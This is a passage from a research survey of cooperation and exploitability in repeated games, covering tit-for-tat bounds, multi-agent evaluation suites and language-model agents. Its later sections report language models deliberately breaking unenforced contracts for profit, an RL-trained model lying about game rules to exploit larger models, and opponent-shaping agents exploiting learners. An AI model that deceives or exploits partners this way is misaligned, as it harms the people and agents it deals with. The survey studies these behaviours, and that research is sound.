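The table alone doesn't prove that tit-for-tat is safe, because another partner might do more damage than a permanent defector. In *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013) prove that in any symmetric game with two players and two moves, tit-for-tat's total payoff never trails its partner's by more than the largest payoff difference possible in a single round. This holds even if the partner knows tit-for-tat's rule, plans indefinitely far ahead and never makes a mistake.

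In the Prisoner's Dilemma that difference is 5. The partner takes a 5-point lead by defecting while tit-for-tat cooperates, and tit-for-tat then defects. To exploit tit-for-tat again, the partner must first cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, which gives back all 5 points. This also limits the shortfall to 1, because tit-for-tat gets 4 points more than its guarantee in that round.

The general proof is short. Let $\Delta(x,y)$ be the partner's lead from a round in which it plays $x$ and tit-for-tat plays $y$. The bound holds exactly when we can give each move a number $f$ such that $\Delta(x,y) = f(x) - f(y)$. Tit-for-tat always plays the partner's previous move, so the leads add up to

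$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left[f(x_t) - f(y_t)\right] = f(x_T) - f(y_0).$$

All the terms in between cancel, leaving the lead from a single round in which the partner plays its last move and tit-for-tat plays its first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $f$ is 5 for defection and 0 for cooperation.

Such numbers may not exist when players have three moves to choose from. Duersch and colleagues give a game in which a partner that cycles through the moves earns 8 points every three rounds, while tit-for-tat earns nothing. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) extends the positive result to some games with more than two players. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) gives a further condition on the payoffs under which tit-for-tat is unbeatable, and an example of a game that doesn't meet this condition.

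Even where the bound holds, it limits only how far tit-for-tat's score falls behind its partner's. In Duersch and colleagues' version of Chicken, both drivers get 3 if they swerve and 0 if they collide. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If tit-for-tat swerves in the first round and its partner always goes straight, they collide in every later round. The partner never leads by more than 3, but tit-for-tat could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point per round by always swerving, so its shortfall from that guaranteed total grows without limit. The risk is smaller in the Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting is both the way to punish a defector and the safe move.

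An agent can also risk less than a full round at the start. Roman and colleagues' agent, ARCTIC, keeps a budget for how much it can risk losing. The budget grows when the agent expects to earn more than its guarantee and shrinks when it expects less. A larger budget makes the agent act more as if its partner will reciprocate and less as if it faces an adversary.

When its partner responds well, an agent can risk each round's winnings on more cooperation later. If every point risked brings back a point of profit, the amount of cooperation the agent can risk grows by a factor of about 1.6 per round. An agent that starts by cooperating 1% of the time can then reach full cooperation in about ten rounds, so the amount it loses through early caution does not grow with the length of the game.

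The trained agents were less successful than this calculation suggests. Roman and colleagues tested them in 100-round games with payoffs of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, where always defecting guarantees at least 25 points. ARCTIC earned 24.82 against a defector, while an agent trained to expect reciprocity from everyone earned 9.89. But two ARCTIC agents playing each other earned only 34.12 each, compared with 75 each for full cooperation. Starting with a full budget instead of an empty one raised this to 45.35 and lowered ARCTIC's score against the defector by only 0.18.

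Roman and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't secure a fair share. If a partner defects every second round against a steady cooperator, the cooperator averages 1.5 points and the partner averages 4. The cooperator's average is still above its guarantee, so a rule that responds only to payoffs below the guarantee would not react.

### When small losses add up

The 1-point limit on tit-for-tat's shortfall applies only within one continuing relationship with a partner whose moves it can see. If tit-for-tat meets a thousand defectors once each, it loses 1 point to every one, just as an unconditional cooperator would, because there is no second round in which to retaliate.

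A single partner can create the same situation by changing its identity. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a defector earns 14 points if it keeps one name and 50 if it returns under a new name each round.

Hidden actions weaken the limit too. If a tit-for-tat agent mistakes half of all defections for cooperation, it cooperates with a permanent defector about half the time, so its shortfall grows by half a point per round. An agent that judges by its own reward can similarly miss defections when that reward depends heavily on luck.

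Repeated forgiveness has the same effect if the agent has no evidence that its partner has changed. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a third of defections, which quickly ends accidental feuds but loses about 334 points to a permanent defector over a thousand rounds.

### Testing an agent

Playing an agent against a scripted defector is an easy way to test whether the agent ever stops cooperating, but it can miss less obvious weaknesses. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, defects only after two defections in a row. Over ten rounds it has a shortfall of 2 points against a permanent defector, so it looks almost as safe as tit-for-tat. But a partner that defects every second round never triggers retaliation. That partner earns 40 points instead of the 30 it would earn by cooperating throughout, while tit-for-two-tats earns 15.

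A broader test pairs the agent with many partners it has never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a suite of 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. Agents can train in a game without limit, but only with each other. The researchers then place them among "bots", separately trained agents with fixed policies, and measure the average reward of the agents under test. These agents are the majority in some scenarios and visitors in others. A further test fills every position with copies of one agent to show what happens if everyone behaves as it does.

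*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios, including games where players have different roles. It tests agents with unfamiliar partners because agents trained together can adapt too closely to each other's habits. A high score in self-play may then be a poor guide to how they and new partners will treat each other.

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues trained three kinds of learner, each in a selfish version and a prosocial version that received the group's average reward. In an eight-player Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial learners did about as well in self-play as their selfish counterparts, but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had learned only how to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

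Peysakhovich and Lerer found that prosocial agents do better in the Stag Hunt, but their agents' partners were still learning and could discover that hunting together gave a higher reward. The bots in Melting Pot never change, so an agent that keeps hunting cannot teach them to join it.

The prosocial agents also did worse than the selfish ones across the whole suite. But in Clean Up, the suite's version of the river-cleaning game, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play. The bots also usually earned more alongside prosocial agents. Leibo and colleagues conclude that doing well in the suite requires an agent to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation.

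A high Melting Pot score can reflect exploiting others as well as resisting exploitation. In one Clean Up scenario, the four agents under test share the game with three bots that eat apples and never clean, so the scenario tests whether a group can cope with defectors. In another, the bots do almost all the cleaning, and the agents score best by eating apples and leaving the cleaning to the bots. The main score therefore rewards agents for exploiting altruists. This exploitation can be seen in the bots' own rewards, but the researchers treat those as a secondary measure.

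Another limitation of fixed partners is that they cannot search for the agent's weaknesses. The most demanding test is to freeze the agent and train a new partner to earn as much as possible against it. Using this test, Weis and colleagues found that an agent that adapted sensibly to its partners could be extorted. Researchers have also trained such partners against language models, as the next section describes.

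If the new partner learns to exploit the agent, the agent has a real weakness. Failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may be safe or the partner may have learned poorly. Melting Pot gives examples of poor learning. Its "exploiters" are agents trained directly in the test scenarios to estimate the highest possible score, and they learn to do well against the bots there rather than against the agent under test. In some competitive games the bots were too strong for the exploiters to learn much, and in Clean Up their selfish learning failed because the game required cooperation.

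A partner trained on its own reward may also overlook ways to hurt the agent that don't benefit the partner. An amTFT agent, for instance, doesn't respond when its partner harms it without gaining anything. For simple agents such as tit-for-tat, we can calculate the partner's best response directly instead of relying on a learner to find it.

### What a cooperator does to its neighbours

In a population, an agent's exploitability can also affect agents that can retaliate. Suppose players meet at random for ten-round games, and strategies with higher average scores become more common. The table gives the row player's score.

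| | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

If a fraction $x$ of the population plays tit-for-tat and everyone else defects, tit-for-tat players score $9 + 21x$ on average and defectors score $10 + 4x$. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads once $x$ exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. Unconditional cooperators never spread among defectors, because if they make up a fraction $x$ of the population instead, they average $30x$ while the defectors average $10 + 40x$.

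Once nearly everyone plays tit-for-tat, however, an unconditional cooperator earns the same 30 points as everybody else. Its share can grow by chance, since nothing selects against it. If that share reaches $y$, a rare defector averages

$$50y + 14(1-y) = 14 + 36y,$$

which is more than the residents' 30 points when $y$ is above 4/9. The unconditional cooperators have then made defection profitable in a population that would otherwise have resisted it.

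Longer games help tit-for-tat spread among defectors much more than they help keep defectors out of a cooperating population. In a game of $n$ rounds, tit-for-tat needs a share above $1/(2n-3)$ to spread among defectors, which is about 0.5% for 100 rounds. Defectors can enter a cooperating population when the share of unconditional cooperators exceeds $(n-2)/(2n-2)$, which stays below one half however long the game lasts.

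Defectors that enter this way don't necessarily take over. If $t$, $c$ and $d$ are the shares of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators and defectors, tit-for-tat earns more than defection when

$$16t > 20c + d.$$

In a population of 40% unconditional cooperators, 40% tit-for-tat players and 20% defectors, defectors average 27.6 points, tit-for-tat players 25.8 and unconditional cooperators 24. The share of unconditional cooperators shrinks fastest, and defection becomes less profitable as they become rarer. Whether the population recovers depends on how many tit-for-tat players remain by then. The calculation leaves out a player that copies its partner for nine rounds and always defects in the tenth, which would earn 32 points against tit-for-tat if everyone knew the length of the game.

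### Leaving a bad partner

To retaliate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player must keep playing with a partner who defected. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, studied agents that could leave instead. Twenty Q-learners played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the conventional payoffs in episodes of 20 rounds. After each round, either player could end the partnership, and both then joined a pool to be randomly rematched. Agents knew nothing about a new partner's past.

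Leaving seems to help defectors at least as much as cooperators if strangers always cooperate at first. A defector can then collect 5 points, leave before the partner retaliates and do the same to the next one. Some agents learned this policy early on, but most soon learned to defect against every new partner, so leaving usually meant facing another defection.

From the second round onwards, the agents gradually learned to play tit-for-tat or always cooperate, and many learned to leave partners that defected. Cooperation levelled off at around 75% after about five million episodes. When the researchers rematched agents at random after every round, the agents quickly learned to defect.

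The initial defection alone is not enough to deter exploitation. If everyone else defects in the first round and cooperates in the second, a player that always defects and leaves after two rounds gets 1 and then 5, an average of 3, which equals the payoff from mutual cooperation. The agents' choice of partners helps explain why cooperation could still last. Cooperators stayed together, so by the end of training a defector that left was likely to meet another defector.

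Starting cooperation is also still risky, but the risk now comes in the second round. If both players defected in the first round, one of them must cooperate without having seen the other do so. Agents with a separate policy for the second round mostly defected in that round too, and cooperated only from the third. Mutual cooperation in that experiment reached only about 60%, so more flexible policies didn't help.

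### Reputation

When players meet only once, information from their other encounters can replace retaliation. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) reports preliminary results from 500 Q-learners that played single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners. Each agent had a good or bad reputation, which its partner could see before choosing a move, and a central rule updated the reputations after each round.

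The reputation rule determined whether the agents cooperated. Under Image Score, an agent gets a good reputation by cooperating and a bad one by defecting, whoever its partner is. Populations with this rule ended up defecting, probably because an agent that refuses to cooperate with a known defector damages its own reputation.

Two rules that avoid this problem led to cooperation. Simple Standing gives an agent a bad reputation only for defecting against a partner with a good reputation. Stern Judging also gives an agent a bad reputation for cooperating with a partner that has a bad one, so it penalises unconditional cooperators as well as unprovoked defectors. Under both rules, cooperation spread rapidly once enough agents had learned to treat partners according to their reputations, and Stern Judging needed fewer such agents.

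These agents always saw accurate reputations. Chiva Gil leaves noisy and dishonest reports for later work, along with games in which cooperation or defection must be judged from a whole sequence of actions. New identities also remain a problem, because a defector can erase its record by returning under another name if newcomers start with a good reputation. Giving newcomers a bad reputation instead means that honest ones have to earn trust first.

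### When agents pay each other to cooperate

Some agents encourage cooperation by giving others part of their own reward. This can help when one player has to do unpaid work, but it creates another opportunity for exploitation. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measures the loss as

$$e_i = \max\left(0,\ G_i^{\text{alone}} - G_i^{\text{paid}}\right),$$

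where $G_i^{\text{paid}}$ is the agent's total reward, including payments, when agents can pay each other, and $G_i^{\text{alone}}$ is what it earns when all agents learn independently without payments.

In one test game, an agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever, which lets the other agent collect 1.1 points at a door. Independent learners stayed where they were and earned 0. When payments were added, one agent learned to pull the lever for its partner, but it kept pulling after the partner stopped paying and ended up with less than 0.

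A fair arrangement was possible, but only within a narrow range. The worker needed at least 1 point to break even, and the other agent could give at most 1.1 without a net loss. Chelărescu added an action that let the agents reject payments. This stopped the exploitation, but the agents also stopped cooperating and both went back to earning 0.

In Cleanup, one agent collected apples and paid the other to clean the river, but it spent so much that it finished with −60 points while the cleaner earned 100. Independent learners earned about 5 each. When the payer reduced its payments, the cleaner stopped working. Letting agents reject payments would not have helped, because the agent that needed protection was the one making them.

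The measure also depends on how well the independent learners do. In the original version of the lever game, the door is worth 10 points, and independent learners both go to it and lose 1 point each. An agent that operates the lever and gets nothing from its partner also loses 1 point, so the measure shows no exploitation even though the partner gets the 10 points.

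## Language models: cooperative at first, greedy after training, and trainable to reciprocate

The agents described so far learned each game from scratch, usually starting with nearly random moves. Developers train a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it by people, and then to follow instructions. Some, called reasoning models, also learn to write out their thinking before they answer. A researcher can describe a game to a language model in words and ask for a move, and the model already has habits from human writing about fairness, bargaining and quite possibly the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. These habits could matter a great deal, because learners' initial behavior helps determine which equilibrium they reach.

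### How models treat their partners before any training

Research on this topic usually starts with *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Elif Akata and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) cite it among the evidence that language models, like people, have difficulty trusting a partner again after a betrayal. This difficulty protects a model from a permanent defector, but it is a poor response to a partner that defected once by mistake.

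*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five small open models treat different kinds of partner differently. Two were ordinary instruction-following models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B), and three were reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think). Each played 30-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma against two extortionate and two generous strategies adapted from Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski's experiment with people.

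Qwen3 cooperated 53 percentage points more often with the generous strategies than with the extorters, and DeepSeek-R1 33 points more often. Olmo and Gemma cooperated at nearly the same rate with both, and Llama tended to cooperate more with the extorters. Llama was also 28 points more likely to cooperate after its partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

Jung and colleagues call this "passive compliance" and regard it as a vulnerability. But full cooperation is the best response to a fixed extorter, so Llama's behaviour may not have lowered its score against these partners. The test mainly shows which models withhold cooperation even when this lowers their own score, as people did. A model that cooperates more after a betrayal would lose heavily to a partner that always defects, but the test didn't include one.

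The reasoning models' written calculations show a different weakness. In one, Qwen3 concludes that defecting gives a higher payoff however likely its partner is to cooperate. This is correct for a single round but ignores how the partner will respond later. Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total. The difference in how Qwen3 treated the two kinds of partner grew from 53 to 80 points, mainly because it now kept cooperating with the generous ones. The reminder made little difference to an instruction-following model.

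The models also responded to reputation. In single-round games with strangers, the reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with partners that had a high public score than with low-scoring ones, and the instruction-following models 37 points more often. Telling the reasoning models that future partners would see their choice raised their cooperation by about 12 points. When the choice was private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a partner with a perfect score than against one just below it, perhaps because a perfect score suggested that the partner would be easy to exploit.

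Jung and colleagues put five copies of one model in each group and told two of them to always cooperate. The other three then cooperated more if they were reasoning models, but not if they were instruction-following ones. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed a few persistent defectors in a population of 104 agents. They report that small, stubborn minorities shifted the group's behaviour in this game and three other scenarios, by an amount that depended on the model.

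Das and Dube examined how a model forms its view of a partner. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed strategies and could see only the ten most recent rounds. After each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers asked the model which strategy its partner was using and what move it would make, and recorded the probability it gave each answer.

Against a partner that always cooperated, the model usually detected this by the middle of the game and started to defect, as a selfish player would have done sooner. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and defected in the other 23.

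The model had more trouble with tit-for-tat. In almost half the rounds against it, the model's reasoning ended with the wrong view of its partner, and in 94.6% of those rounds it had reached the right view earlier and then abandoned it. After several rounds of mutual defection, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a permanent defector and kept defecting. Ten rounds of mutual defection look the same with either partner, so the model could not always have identified its partner from the record. It could have found out by cooperating once and accepting a loss in that round.

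### How much the wording of a prompt matters

All these tests depend on a written description of the game and of the player's role. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, measured the effect of changing the description's format but not its meaning. They described the model's role, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, in a paragraph of prose, a bulleted list or a table. The models then played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the conventional payoffs, in 30 runs for each format.

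When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the bulleted list than with the prose. The format changed the rate by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Against a partner that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the prose. This is the largest difference the payoffs allow, so the model must have defected in almost every round with the table and cooperated in almost every round with the prose, even though its stated aim was the same.

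Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the same payoffs in moral terms made models more cooperative, while changing the layout of the game's history usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points.

One prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model is cooperative. The large effect of Jung and colleagues' one-sentence reminder also suggests that a model's behavior depends on the prompt's wording. Comparing how a model treats different partners under the same prompt is safer because the wording stays the same, but a prompt that makes the model defect against everyone would hide any reciprocity.

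### Breaking contracts when it pays

Newer and much larger models behave more calculatingly. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulated catering business. A customer pays a supplier in instalments, and the supplier buys ingredients and delivers meals. Payments and deliveries alternate over 11 weeks, and nothing enforces the contract.

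To separate keeping a contract from negotiating one, the researchers gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and paired them with programmed partners. One partner, a conditional complier, keeps the contract until the other side breaks it, then stops trading, much like grim trigger. Another, an exploiter, never pays or delivers. The table shows the models' average results, with the conditional complier in the last row for comparison.

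| Agent | Gain as customer of a complier | Profit as supplier to a complier | Supplier games with an unprovoked breach | Profit as supplier to an exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 347.1 | 53.9 | 41.7% | −19.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 355.8 | 40.7 | 16.1% | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 366.1 | 54.7 | 28.9% | 0 |
| Conditional complier | 343.8 | 49.0 | 2.8% | 0 |

As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than the conditional complier by breaking contracts with a partner that had kept to them. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the meals. The partner could then no longer retaliate, as in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

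Claude Opus 5 reasoned similarly as a supplier. In one example, it delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then broke the contract because that was cheaper than fulfilling it. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, Sajja and Zimmermann classed 93.6% of customers' breaches and 55.6% of suppliers' as deliberate. Breaches were about as common when contracts were easier to fulfil, so difficulty doesn't explain them.

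The models were much harder to exploit than an unconditional cooperator. When a partner broke the contract first, they retaliated in 89.5% to 100% of games. But some retaliated late. Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 as a supplier because it kept buying ingredients for a customer that never paid, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

The prompts told the models simply to maximise their own gain, and each contract was a single deal with a known end. A selfish player would also defect at the end of such a deal, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would behave with other instructions. When the researchers told them not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate of unprovoked breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. With both additions, the models' gains as customers fell towards the complier's, and as suppliers they earned considerably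 less than the complier. The instruction made the models more trustworthy but cost the businesses they represented money, so those businesses have a reason to leave it out.

### Messages and lessons

Models can also influence each other with words. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) compares two approaches using Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. In one, agents exchange messages, and in the other, they receive lessons from earlier games.

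In a four-player Stag Hunt with one model of each kind, the agents never hunted the stag. When each could first send the others a single word, they hunted it 96.7% of the time. In groups of two pairs of related models, the messages raised the rate from 52.2% to 100%. The messages were not binding, but an agent in the Stag Hunt has no reason to lie about wanting to hunt, so a message could reassure the others that it would join them.

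Messages worked less well in a ten-round public goods game where agents could pay to fine each other. When the pool multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the lower payoff to agents being exploited and punished after announcing they would cooperate.

When the pool multiplied contributions by 4, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 457.9 to 480. But if four players divide the pool equally, as is usual, a multiplier of 4 gives each player back every token they contribute, so they lose nothing by contributing and the game is no longer a dilemma. Messages did harm when each agent could gain by free-riding on the others, but here the agents only had to coordinate.

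Agents played a series of games that began with three-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and ended with the public goods game. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote strategic advice, which the researchers added to the agents' prompts for the next game. The models' parameters didn't change. Agents that went through the whole series earned 153.6 tokens in the final game, 27.4% less than the 211.7 earned by agents that played only that game.

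The advice caused most of this damage. When Madmoun and Lahlou kept the same series of games but replaced the advice with neutral remarks such as "Consider your options carefully", the agents earned 251.1 tokens. Of the reasoning they examined, 62% showed what they call "learned pessimism" with the original advice, compared with less than 5% with the neutral remarks. One DeepSeek agent defected in the first round because it had learned from the earlier games to expect mutual defection. Defection is the rational choice in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so the advice drawn from that game was sound, but it was wrong for the next game. Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that the agents might have learned something better from a series that began with coordination games.

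### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

Lessons in a prompt affect a model only while the prompt is present, but reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three ten-round games. In the first, the Prisoner's Dilemma, they called the moves A and B and never named the game, so that the models could not simply rely on what they had read about it.

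The second, Split No-Comm, resembles the Negotiation Game. Two agents divide hats, books and balls, and each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to each agent. Both can see all the values, which differ between the agents for at least one kind of item. Each agent says how many of each kind it wants, and the same proportional rule divides the items.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. In each round, two agents divide ten coins, and each gets a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message, and then both state at the same time how many coins they claim. Both see the hands and claims before the next round, so each can tell whether the other lied.

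If both agents are honest and let the holder of the winning hand take everything, that agent gets 100 points and the other gets none, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always claim all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. An agent that always claims everything from an honest partner averages 52.5, only 2.5 more than if it were honest, while its partner's average falls by 25.

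Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, using a standard policy-gradient method in which each agent maximised its own reward. In all three games, every model ended at or near the payoff it would get if both agents played greedily. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model started out more cooperatively and drifted towards defection. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models began with low rewards and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, agents typically told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

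These models therefore followed the same incentive to defect as naive learners, even though they started out cooperative. Learning from their own rewards alongside another agent doing the same was enough to make them defect, without anyone instructing or rewarding them to exploit others.

### Training a language model to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, which adds a term that rewards good treatment by the partner and punishes bad treatment. The term requires an estimate of how much better than expected each round turned out. Small agents usually get this estimate from a second network, but such networks have proved unreliable for language models, and sampling many continuations from every point in a conversation would take too much computation.

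The researchers instead played groups of $K$ games in which chance events, such as the hands in Trust-and-Split, were the same. They estimated the advantage at step $t$ of game $k$ as

$$A_t^{(k)} \approx G_t^{(k)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m \neq k} G_t^{(m)},$$

where $G_t^{(k)}$ is the agent's discounted reward from that step on. Because all the games in a group had the same luck, the differences between them came from what the agents did. This matters most in Trust-and-Split, where a change of hand makes a coin worth ten times as much.

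The agents also played about half their training games against earlier versions of themselves. Removing this practice had little effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Trust-and-Split, but in Split No-Comm the average reward fell from 111.4 to 82.7, almost exactly the greedy level. Removing the grouped games lowered the reward in Trust-and-Split from 41.3 to 27.0. Removing only the Advantage Alignment term made the agents greedy in every run.

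Giving the term too much weight also caused problems. The term multiplies the two players' advantages, so it is positive when both are negative, and an agent could increase it by doing badly when the other player was also doing badly. The researchers therefore used the smallest weight that reliably prevented greedy play in each game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperate, and lost only the first round to an agent that always defects. In Split No-Comm, they earned 109.8 points per round with each other, about 86% of the maximum, while two greedy agents earned 82.5 each. Against a greedy partner, they earned 82.0 and the partner earned 86.5, whereas an agent that always cooperates earned 68.3 and its greedy partner earned 141.7. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explaining what counted as cooperation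 produced similar behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but no robust cooperation in the other two games.

It is hard to write a fixed cooperator or defector for Trust-and-Split because the players have to talk, so Piche and colleagues trained the cooperators on the sum of both players' rewards and the defectors on their own reward. The table gives average points per round.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's score | Partner's score |
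|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | Defector | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The cooperators have the same objective as the prosocial agents with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the same strength and weakness. An agent that always claims ten coins gets at least five, whatever its partner does, which guarantees it 27.5 points per round. Against a defector, the cooperators fell 10 points short of that, while the Advantage Alignment agents fell 1.3 points short. The Advantage Alignment agents also gave their partners a reason to cooperate, since a cooperator earned 37.1 points with them and a defector earned 30.0.

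The Advantage Alignment agents still lost about 13 points over the whole game to a greedy partner. An agent that shared honestly in the first round and then claimed everything would lose only about 2.5 to a greedy partner that told the truth about its hand, so the Advantage Alignment agents probably gave their partner several chances or retaliated only in part.

The averages also combine two kinds of training run. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If the agents from those runs earned 27.5 points with each other, the other six must have averaged about 46, much closer to the maximum of 50.

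The failed runs may also explain why the agents seemed to exploit unconditional cooperators in this game. If the two greedy agents treated cooperators as the trained defectors did, the other six earned about 43 points against cooperators, who earned about 44. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation gives the successful agents about 131 points and the cooperators about 114, so even the successful agents probably took more than an equal share there.

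Piche and colleagues always paired agents with the same run number, so the only Advantage Alignment agent each one played was a copy of itself. The results therefore don't show whether two agents that learned separately would understand each other, which is a concern in a game with free conversation. All the successful agents were versions of Qwen-2.5. When the researchers used the same settings to train Olmo3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model began to produce malformed text. Every game had two players, so the experiments don't address the problem of retaliation in groups.

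### Learners that search for a weakness

Piche and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, in which they trained new agents against fixed partners. In Trust-and-Split, they trained a Qwen-2.5-7B agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model running with low reasoning effort. The agent did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger model, and the gap between their rewards kept growing.

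One of its methods was to lie about the rules. When it had scissors and its partner had rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, which would mean that it valued the coins more and its partner should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B, run with low reasoning effort, accepted this. In the example that the researchers examined, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that its partner was lying. GPT-5 nano, also run with low reasoning effort, fell for the same kind of lie after about 150 steps, though the researchers could afford only one run. Neither test shows whether a stronger model, or the same model with more time to reason, would be fooled.

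When the new agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent instead, it learned to cooperate because it could not earn more by exploiting its partner. amTFT similarly taught a selfish learner to cooperate in the Coin Game. The Advantage Alignment agent, however, is a language model that follows the conversation without seeing its partner's private hand or rewards. It needs the partner's rewards only during its own training.

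### Language models that shape other learners

An agent that can influence how another agent learns can also use that influence to exploit it. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, built ShapeLLM, which adapts the approach of MFOS and SHAPER to language models. The shaper plays five 20-round games in a row with a naive learner. The learner updates its parameters after each game, but the shaper updates only after all five, to increase its total reward. The shaper's prompt contains the players' last moves and a running count of the four outcomes, so it can track how its partner is changing.

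Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1 point each per round. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the learner 0.10. These scores imply a temptation payoff of about 4, so the shaper was exploiting the learner in almost every round. The shaper began training by sharply cutting its own cooperation, held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. The result was similar whether the learner initially cooperated 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

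The learner had almost stopped trying defection, which may be why it didn't discover that always defecting would earn it more. The final scores come from games played after training, when neither agent could change, so they don't show how long the exploitation would have lasted against a partner that kept learning.

In Chicken, the shaper learned to go straight and earned 2.98 points, while its partner earned 1.01. Two naive learners averaged 2 points because either could be the one that swerved.

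Shaping helped both players when the same outcome was best for both. In the Stag Hunt, nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on the safe choice, and the average reward was 1.30. With a shaper, all the pairs learned to hunt together, and both players' rewards rose to about 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not its partner's, so that mutual cooperation gave the shaper its highest reward. Every run then ended in mutual cooperation, although the partner could still have gained in any single round by defecting.

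In a variant where the shaper received the sum of both players' payoffs, the equilibrium moved to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects, as with the earlier prosocial agents. Valuing mutual cooperation specifically, by contrast, gives the shaper a reason to hold out for its partner's cooperation.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested ShapeLLM with just one small model, and its agents could only choose between two single-word moves, so it is unclear how well larger models could shape each other in conversation. They point out that if a deployed model keeps learning from its interactions, partners with no access to it might be able to shape it in this way. Piche and colleagues froze their reciprocating agents before testing them against new learners, so their results don't show whether such an agent would stay reciprocal if it kept learning from a partner trying to shape it.
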